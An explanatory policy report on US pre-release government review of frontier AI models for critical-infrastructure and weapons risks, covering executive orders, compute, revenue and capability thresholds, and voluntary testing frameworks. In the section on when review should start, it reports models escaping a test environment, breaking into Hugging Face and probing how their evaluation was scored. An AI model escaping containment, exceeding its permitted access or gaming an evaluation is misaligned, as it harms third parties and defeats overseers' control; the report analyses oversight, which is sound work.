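# Government review of AI systems before release for risks to critical infrastructure and help with weapons of mass destruction

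## Why governments want to examine some AI systems before release

In a pre-release review of AI, a government or a body acting for one examines a new AI system before the developer offers it to the public. Such reviews concern a small number of systems called frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Several governments have proposed or begun such reviews, mainly because of two dangers. A frontier model might attack or run critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger a country, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications. It might also help someone build a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), meaning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon able to cause mass casualties.

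### The two dangers

Water utilities control their pumps with small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. These are a type of operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. In August 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned that attackers were targeting one family of these controllers, the Siemens S7 series. The attackers were scanning the internet for exposed controllers and preparing AI-generated attack scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). A successful attack could stop an industrial process or damage the machinery. The warning came during a wave of attacks on US water systems that Iran-linked groups were suspected of carrying out (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water*).

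In that campaign, people chose the targets and used AI to write the tools. Reviewers also worry about a model that can find and exploit a weakness with little human direction.

The second danger is that an AI system could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. A person with no laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous bacterium can already learn a good deal from textbooks and search engines, but might fail because the culture dies and they don't know why. A model that could diagnose the problem as well as an experienced microbiologist might help them continue. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them, so a model that only repeats textbooks provides none.

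It is harder to establish how much current models help attackers than to show that AI-written attack scripts exist. In 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards (measures such as refusals, filters and access limits that keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities) because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Those tests did not establish that the models do help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a firmer view, an international expert consensus that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. That consensus is still a judgement, which is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

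### Why the moment before release matters

The argument for review before release is simplest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Other people can also retrain them to get around the built-in safeguards, according to *Beyond the binary* by the think tank CFG. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert survey of the field, also found that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. If a developer is going to publish the weights, a bad test result can change what the public receives only if it comes before publication.

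When a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can still add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model after release, so the case for reviewing it beforehand has to rest on attackers moving faster than defenders. An attacker can start using a new model on the day it appears and may reach a target within days. A defender has to learn of the weakness, then obtain, test and install a repair on equipment that may run day and night. The scripts in the August campaign came alongside attacks on vulnerabilities that were already known, which suggests that repairs can lag well behind the discovery of a weakness.

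A developer can give trusted partners a head start by letting them use a new model before the public does. These organisations usually use the time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The government's share of the head start is the review window, the number of days it has to examine a model before the next stage of release.

A head start of a few weeks helps much less against a biological weapon, because defenders have no patch to install in that time. An early review can still reveal that the safeguards fail, in time for the developer to strengthen them.

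### The case for acting later

Opponents of pre-release review point out that a model harms nobody until somebody uses it, and that there are other points at which someone could stop a harmful use. For example, a pump controller that nobody can reach from the internet is safe from a remote script, whether a person or a machine wrote it. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposes this kind of protection, with stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. The International AI Safety Report also recommends strengthening critical infrastructure, as part of a broader effort to make societies more resilient.

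Even after an AI system is released, suppliers of synthetic DNA can help stop someone from using it to build a pathogen by checking both the DNA sequence ordered and the customer. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the first broad US order on the risks of advanced AI, directed officials to draw up a screening framework for these suppliers. It also directed agencies that fund life-science research to make buying from participating suppliers a condition of funding.

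Unlike a review, controls like these work whatever model the attacker used, including a foreign one or one downloaded years ago. They also leave harmless users alone, while a review delays everyone. That delay matters because the models under suspicion are often useful. CFG worries about open weights but credits them with enabling research and widening access to powerful tools.

For infrastructure, this case is strong where the weakness is old and the remedy is known. It is weaker where a new model can find flaws that nobody had noticed, and weaker still at small utilities with no security staff, which is why Kramer and colleagues want outside help for them. DNA screening covers only one route to a biological weapon. It doesn't prevent the use of an organism taken from nature or of a chemical weapon, and the 2023 framework put pressure on suppliers mainly through their customers' grants.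 Few people on either side would therefore rely on one kind of control alone. They disagree about whether a review catches enough of what later controls would miss to justify making everyone wait.

### Testing, reporting, licensing and emergency orders

Much of the public argument runs together four powers that a government might hold.

Testing means running the model to measure what it can do. Officials may do it themselves or leave it to the developer. Reporting means the developer gives officials information, which may include test results. Officials can learn from a report that a model is dangerous and still have no power to act. Under licensing, also called preclearance, a developer needs the government's permission before releasing a model. An emergency order restricts or withdraws a particular model because of an urgent danger, even if the model is already in use.

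A government can test AI systems before release without having the power to block them. In a voluntary review, the developer agrees to the examination, and the government gains no formal power to refuse release, no matter how thorough the tests are. The law requires a compulsory review before release, and that review may or may not include a power to refuse. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review and expressly ruled out any licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Yet the same administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that lawmakers weigh that step alongside the order's voluntary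 approach.

American law makes some of these powers much easier to use than others. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, reviewed the statutes a president could use without waiting for Congress. They found that the president could readily collect information under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president influence industry for national defence. A president can therefore require companies to report without new legislation. Export rules already require licences to send some software and data abroad. In an emergency, one statute authorises broad economic sanctions and another allows the government to seize or shut down electronic devices, though they thought it unlikely to use the second. They concluded that existing law could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models,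 so a general licence for AI models would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

### What the United States required, from 2023 to early 2026

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 required developers to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses across many targets; and evading human control by deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block them.

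Nobody can test for these abilities in a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write a better criterion. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training and had sufficiently fast internal connections. Running continuously at exactly that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold for a model.

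Developers of covered models had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to report how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

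The text only required reporting. It did not require companies to run a particular test or get approval before release, so a developer could report an alarming result and release the model the next day. In January 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, described a more ambitious aim, saying officials wanted assurance that a system was safe before its public release (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). But companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests (Boak, 2024).

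The Commerce Department put the duty into effect by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It did so on January 26, 2024, according to its later proposal for a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal would have required companies to report every quarter on the past three months and their plans for the next six. A company that no longer met the criteria could have stopped reporting only after confirming for seven consecutive quarters that nothing had changed. The information collected would have included results from testing whether models could help non-experts with weapons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

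Much of the department's justification concerned whether American arms makers would have good, reliable models to build on. It focused on defence supply because of the law it relied on, a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president gather information. The department had mostly used that section to survey industries that matter to defence, and some Republican officials and industry groups questioned whether it could cover AI safety tests. One objection was that the law is about production and gives no basis for restriction. Writing in July 2024, Bullock and colleagues thought the public arguments against the order were legally dubious, but no court had yet ruled on them. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarises a mid-November copy of the rule, which was then still a proposal.

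Direct testing by the government, by contrast, began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST after the 2023 order, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding without legal force, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the test results.

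In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that made this testing a permanent responsibility of federal agencies. Within 180 days, the AI Safety Institute was to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of how a model could aid cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, was to seek a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks and to complete an initial evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. For chemical and biological threats, agencies first had to produce a roadmap for classified tests, within 210 days. If officials concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would send the finding and any recommendations to the developer,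 which was not required to act on them.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). According to CIO Dive's coverage of his 2026 order, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome. The revocation removed the only compulsory element. The October 2024 memorandum was not on the list, but Trump ordered a review of all the previous administration's national security memoranda, with recommendations for rescission due in 45 days.

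On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, would continue as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He gave the centre the added job of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It would also evaluate rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors.

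The work changed less than the language used to describe it. CAISI stayed inside NIST, kept the task of making voluntary agreements with developers, and was to lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The 2024 memorandum had also put those three risks at the top of the institute's list. The new list left out the autonomy of AI systems and risks to civil rights, which the memorandum had included. In early 2026, there was still no federal rule requiring developers to show CAISI their new models.

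## Deciding which systems are reviewed and when

A rule that makes developers show new models to the government has to define which models it covers. A voluntary scheme also needs a definition, so that developers know whether officials want to see their model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, recommends choosing a test that matches the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, the test should measure whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Most lawmakers have started from computing power instead.

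### Computation and cost

California's SB 53, a transparency law from September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset), according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses only the 10^26 threshold to decide which systems it covers, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

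A threshold on training computation works as a filter because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. It also exempts almost all developers from review. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models exceeded 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and none was known to exceed 10^26.

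A developer can build a powerful model and stay below the compute threshold for review, for example by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. One proposal is that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold in training compute when a developer reuses a model like this. Enlarging an existing model, instead of training a big one from scratch, can save 20 to 76 percent.

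A developer can also use more inference, the computation a model performs while answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of inference usually cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26, though each answer would cost far more. That expense would deter a casual user more than a state with one valuable target. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none counts inference.

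Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that by late 2024 was already beating many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Companies have a reason to economise on computation even if they aren't trying to avoid regulation, because it costs money, as Dean Ball had argued earlier in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, reply that for any fixed amount of inference, the model with more training still tends to do better. That is a good reason to look at the largest models first, but smaller ones could still be dangerous.

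The operations are hard to count because training runs fail and restart, and developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting everything a project used, because a developer who reports only the final run can leave out much of the computation. The developer would still be the one reporting the total, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check it. A developer might also spread training across many small computing clusters that nobody monitors, which *The Closing Window* (2026) treats as one of the main threats to training thresholds.

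Some bills also use the cost of computation. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing, so a company with its own cheap chips could not have reported a lower figure. Legislators added the cost condition because computing gets cheaper, and a fixed number of operations would eventually cover models far behind the frontier. But when prices halve, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so a model can fall outside the rule without being any less dangerous. Distillation and heavy inference get around both a cost test and a count of operations.

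Most defenders of these thresholds don't claim that computation measures danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, propose using it as an initial filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a system in which officials test every model above the threshold and restrict only those that do badly. The California report accepts a similar role for computation, if lawmakers use it at all.

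A filter like this needs frequent adjustment, and American legislation makes that difficult. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. Under SB 53, a state department makes yearly recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have officials review the thresholds at least every two years but would only let them raise them. Raising a threshold deals with the growing number of old models above it, but officials would have no power to lower it if better algorithms made a dangerous model possible with 10^25 operations.

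### Revenue

SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly. Officials can check revenue against a company's accounts, and the threshold protects start-ups from paperwork they may not have the staff to handle.

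A revenue test misses a laboratory with rich investors and few customers. The California report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model. Used alone, the test would also cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A developer could try to avoid it by splitting into several companies, which is why SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates.

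The House sponsors' June 2026 draft used a $500 million revenue test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their July bill instead applies to developers that both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. This would cover a well-funded laboratory once it has modest sales, but not one that spends billions and sells nothing.

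### Measured capability

A capability test is based on what a model can do, regardless of what it cost or who made it. Executive Order 14409 uses one, with a classified threshold for cyber abilities. Senator Mark Warner's bill, S.5061, would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security or public health, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). That wording, like the definition in Biden's order, also covers models whose safeguards hide what they can do.

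Such a test detects only the abilities it was designed to measure. The test in the executive order measures cyber skills, so the order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The think tank IAPS also noted that the order does not specify which factors will determine whether a model is covered. Developers can't easily prepare for a review if they can't predict whether their models will qualify.

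Officials have to test a model to learn whether it needs review, and no agency can test every model, so they will depend on developers to come forward. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Unlike a fixed score, this threshold moves as the field advances, without new legislation. However, a specialised biology model would probably do badly on general tests and so fall outside the definition.

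### Intended use in critical infrastructure

A rule based on use would select systems for review according to the job the model is given. It could cover any AI system that controls pumps or circuit breakers, even one with a fairly weak model. It would not help against an attacker, who has no reason to declare an intended use. A developer could avoid the rule by forbidding infrastructure work in its terms of service, which would leave a plant's operator responsible for a model it didn't build. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that users can do much about faults that arose in training.

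They also warn that use-based rules can cover more than intended. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI decisions that affect access to jobs, banking and other services. In their reading, it defined a decision so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment. A use-based rule for infrastructure would have to distinguish a model that sets the chlorine dose in drinking water from one that drafts the water company's letters.

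### One example through every test

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trains a general model with 3 × 10^26 operations, spends $500 million on the computation, and finds that the model is very good at hacking. A start-up trains a small model on DNA sequences with 2 × 10^23 operations, for less than $1 million, and it turns out to be good at redesigning viruses. Another start-up spends $50 million and uses 3 × 10^25 operations to distil the large general model into a cheaper one. A small engineering firm takes an ordinary model, trained with 10^24 operations for about $2 million, and connects it to the controls of a water plant. The two start-ups, the engineering firm and the ordinary model's developer all have little revenue.

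| Test | Large general model | Small biology model | Distilled model | Ordinary model running a water plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| More than $100 million of computation | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed, unless the large company made it | Missed |
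| Measured dangerous capability | Covered | Covered only if the tests include biology | Covered if it kept the hacking skill | Probably missed |
| Intended use in critical infrastructure | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |

Biden's order would have covered the biology model through its lower threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. None of the later American thresholds described here has an equivalent. A capability test performs best across the cases in the table, but its result comes last, because the model must first be built and tested. In the water plant case, the danger comes from the model's connection to the controls, so examining the model before release would probably find nothing, and a rule for plant operators would work better.

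### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead of sorting models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that this list of companies changes much more slowly than the technology, so the law would need fewer updates. They compare AI to banking, where the law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky.

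Their stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful models. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Or it might have a capable model with little information about pathogens and a weaker one with a lot, which become dangerous when someone combines them. A company-wide rule can cover all three cases.

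They expect companies to try splitting their spending, but note that banking and labour law already have tests for whether firms are under common control. An attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

The California report's objections to developer-level tests apply only partly to a threshold for AI spending, which won't cover a retailer that is trying out chatbots, as a headcount or revenue test might. But the DeepSeek objection and the example above still apply, because a $1 billion test would miss both start-ups and the water plant. Arnold and Bernardo preferred computation, combined with capability tests, because it is clear and measurable and tends to track risk. They also thought these models' special challenges come from the models themselves, not from their makers, who vary considerably. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very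 good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

For a review before release, the developer test seems most useful for deciding which developers officials should watch continuously. It can't replace a capability test for specialised biology models, whose makers may never spend close to $1 billion.

### When review should start

Before training, officials can know who the developer is, what its budget is and how much computation it plans to use, but they cannot assess the model's abilities because there is no model to test yet. They could still examine how the company will protect the finished model from theft and which tests it intends to run.

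The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows that some dangers arise before public release. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, two of the company's most advanced models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The evaluation group METR found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

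No outside customer had to receive the models for this to happen. A reviewer at public release would also have examined a different configuration, with the safeguards switched on. Review under the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, might also have come too late. The order lets developers ask whether a model still under development qualifies, but the government gets access at most 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.

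The incident led lawmakers to push for mandatory testing before deployment, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than evaluation. A testing requirement that used this definition would not have applied to OpenAI's evaluation. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

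Reviewing a model before internal use is difficult because testing is itself a kind of internal use. Nobody can measure how well a model hacks without running it, and it could escape from a government laboratory too. So reviewers would first have to check that the test environment is cut off from the internet and that someone who can stop the run is watching. A full review of every experimental version would bring research to a halt. SB 53 requires much less. Large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could use these summaries to spot a pattern of carelessness, but they might not learn that a particular test had gone wrong until weeks later.

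A law could require officials to finish their review before a model's release to partners or before its public release. Finishing before partner release means officials can catch a serious problem while few people have access, but partners start repairing their own systems later. Warner's bill would require access at least 21 days before a model enters commerce. In either case, officials would need to recheck the safeguards shortly before public release, because developers may still be changing them after the capability tests.

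### Reviewing a model again after it changes

Developers keep changing models after release, and requiring a new review for every small adjustment would be unworkable. SB 53 requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model but leaves each large developer to describe how it decides what qualifies. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write the criteria. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model, and releasing the weights. Releasing the weights deserves a new review even if the model hasn't changed, because nobody can recall the copies.

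The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the change matters. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training computation, because general performance improves measurably at about that point. Yet fine-tuning took less than 10 percent in the three families of models they plotted. They note that it can still have a significant effect on narrow tasks, and helping with one step in making a weapon is such a task.

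An old model's abilities may grow without further training if its developer gives it access to the internet or lets it think for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore have large developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they had found, and report separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk. They would require the separate report whether or not the company called the result a new model. Their plan still depends on the developer noticing the change, and it would not apply to the engineering firm at the water plant, which gave an ordinary model a dangerous job without altering it.

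## Voluntary review in the United States under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary review and its test of hacking skill, was largely a response to one model.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company kept it from the public. The administration first became alarmed because of Mythos, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes how the administration had until then given American AI companies a relatively free hand. Officials could hardly dismiss the warning as a regulator's excuse, because it came from the company that stood to profit from selling the model.

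CAISI first responded by expanding an existing arrangement. In May, it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, adding them to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had submitted models since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought voluntary tests were enough to protect the public. It thought compulsory powers would tempt officials to block models until developers made political concessions, such as explaining why a model disagrees with federal policy.

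Washington Technology reported that the White House had an executive order ready in May, but Trump put off signing it. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which POLITICO called a downsized version. On June 5 he added a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models. The government therefore wants to use the same models it is reviewing. The Congressional Research Service notes that early access gives agencies time to look for offensive as well as defensive uses.

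### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the order gave three departments until August 1 to design the review: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The departments' first task was to build a classified benchmark to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how well a model must do on it to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. That phrase follows a sentence about setting the threshold, and it could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both.

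The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, as it reads the order, one official sets the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time, which could be a problem in a review that lasts a month at most.

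A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order's text, the period ends when those partners get the model, though press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum period for government or partner access, so a developer that gave the government two days and its partners a week would still be within the wording.

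While officials have access, they must meet suitable requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements matter because the review gathers sensitive information about several companies' models in federal systems, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a possible target for attackers. The Service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

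The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, to make critical infrastructure more secure. Another section of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, so that a flaw one partner finds can lead to repairs elsewhere. But the order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for clearinghouse funding in its 2027 budget request.

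The order gives no criteria for choosing partners. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access by early August, when the government had still published no rules on who was eligible. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, calls this industrial policy without accountability. Organisations with early access can start building products before others, as well as repair their systems first. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish eligibility criteria based on what an organisation does.

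The last clause of section 3 rules out mandatory licensing, but it restricts the government less than it seems to. As Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. The clause also applies only to section 3, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models ten days later, which is why some critics call the review voluntary in name only.

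A developer that thinks the NSA director has misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order, which states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

### Who tests for biological and chemical risks

The order does not mention biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. CAISI remains the body that tests for biological and chemical risks, under its separate agreements with developers and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 instructions. The 2024 memorandum had assigned testing for nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department, and the new order does not mention that work either.

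The narrow scope makes some sense because Mythos raised a cyber problem, the NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and early access for partners helps mainly against cyberattacks. But the order does not connect the two kinds of testing. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it would have to rely on its own agreement with the developer, or on persuasion.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well CAISI does this job. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy.

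### The unpublished framework

On August 3, an official said the voluntary framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not release it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials also declined to say when companies would begin using the framework.

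The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the Office of the National Cyber Director to read the document. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The document may therefore not have been finished. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and the Commerce secretary were leading the work jointly.

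The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Two people with knowledge of the August meeting gave a similar account in the Yicai article, adding that the exemption applied for now. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese developers who have little reason to send their work to the NSA. A review is also easier to run if it covers only the most capable American products. But if an American developer published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos, that model would fall outside the review, even though early review would be most useful in that case.

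According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know. One question was whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could interfere with testing by Britain's AI institute, which CAISI was supposed to work with.

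The government has not published a list of participants either. The five companies with CAISI agreements are the clearest cases, though signing with CAISI does not mean joining the NSA-led framework. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models too. Meta sent people to the August meeting, but reading the rules there did not commit it to following them.

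### The September accord and the October task force

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on how companies should control their own frontier models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should both check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems reported.

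The accord goes further than the June order by covering biological and chemical threats and by applying during training, when a model from OpenAI or Anthropic might escape from a test long before any release to partners. However, it does not give the government access to models or require companies to wait for anyone's findings before releasing them. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign the accord.

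The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced the accord with Trump, called it a "statement of principles", and that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Trump also called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", though his June order asks the NSA to do much the same.

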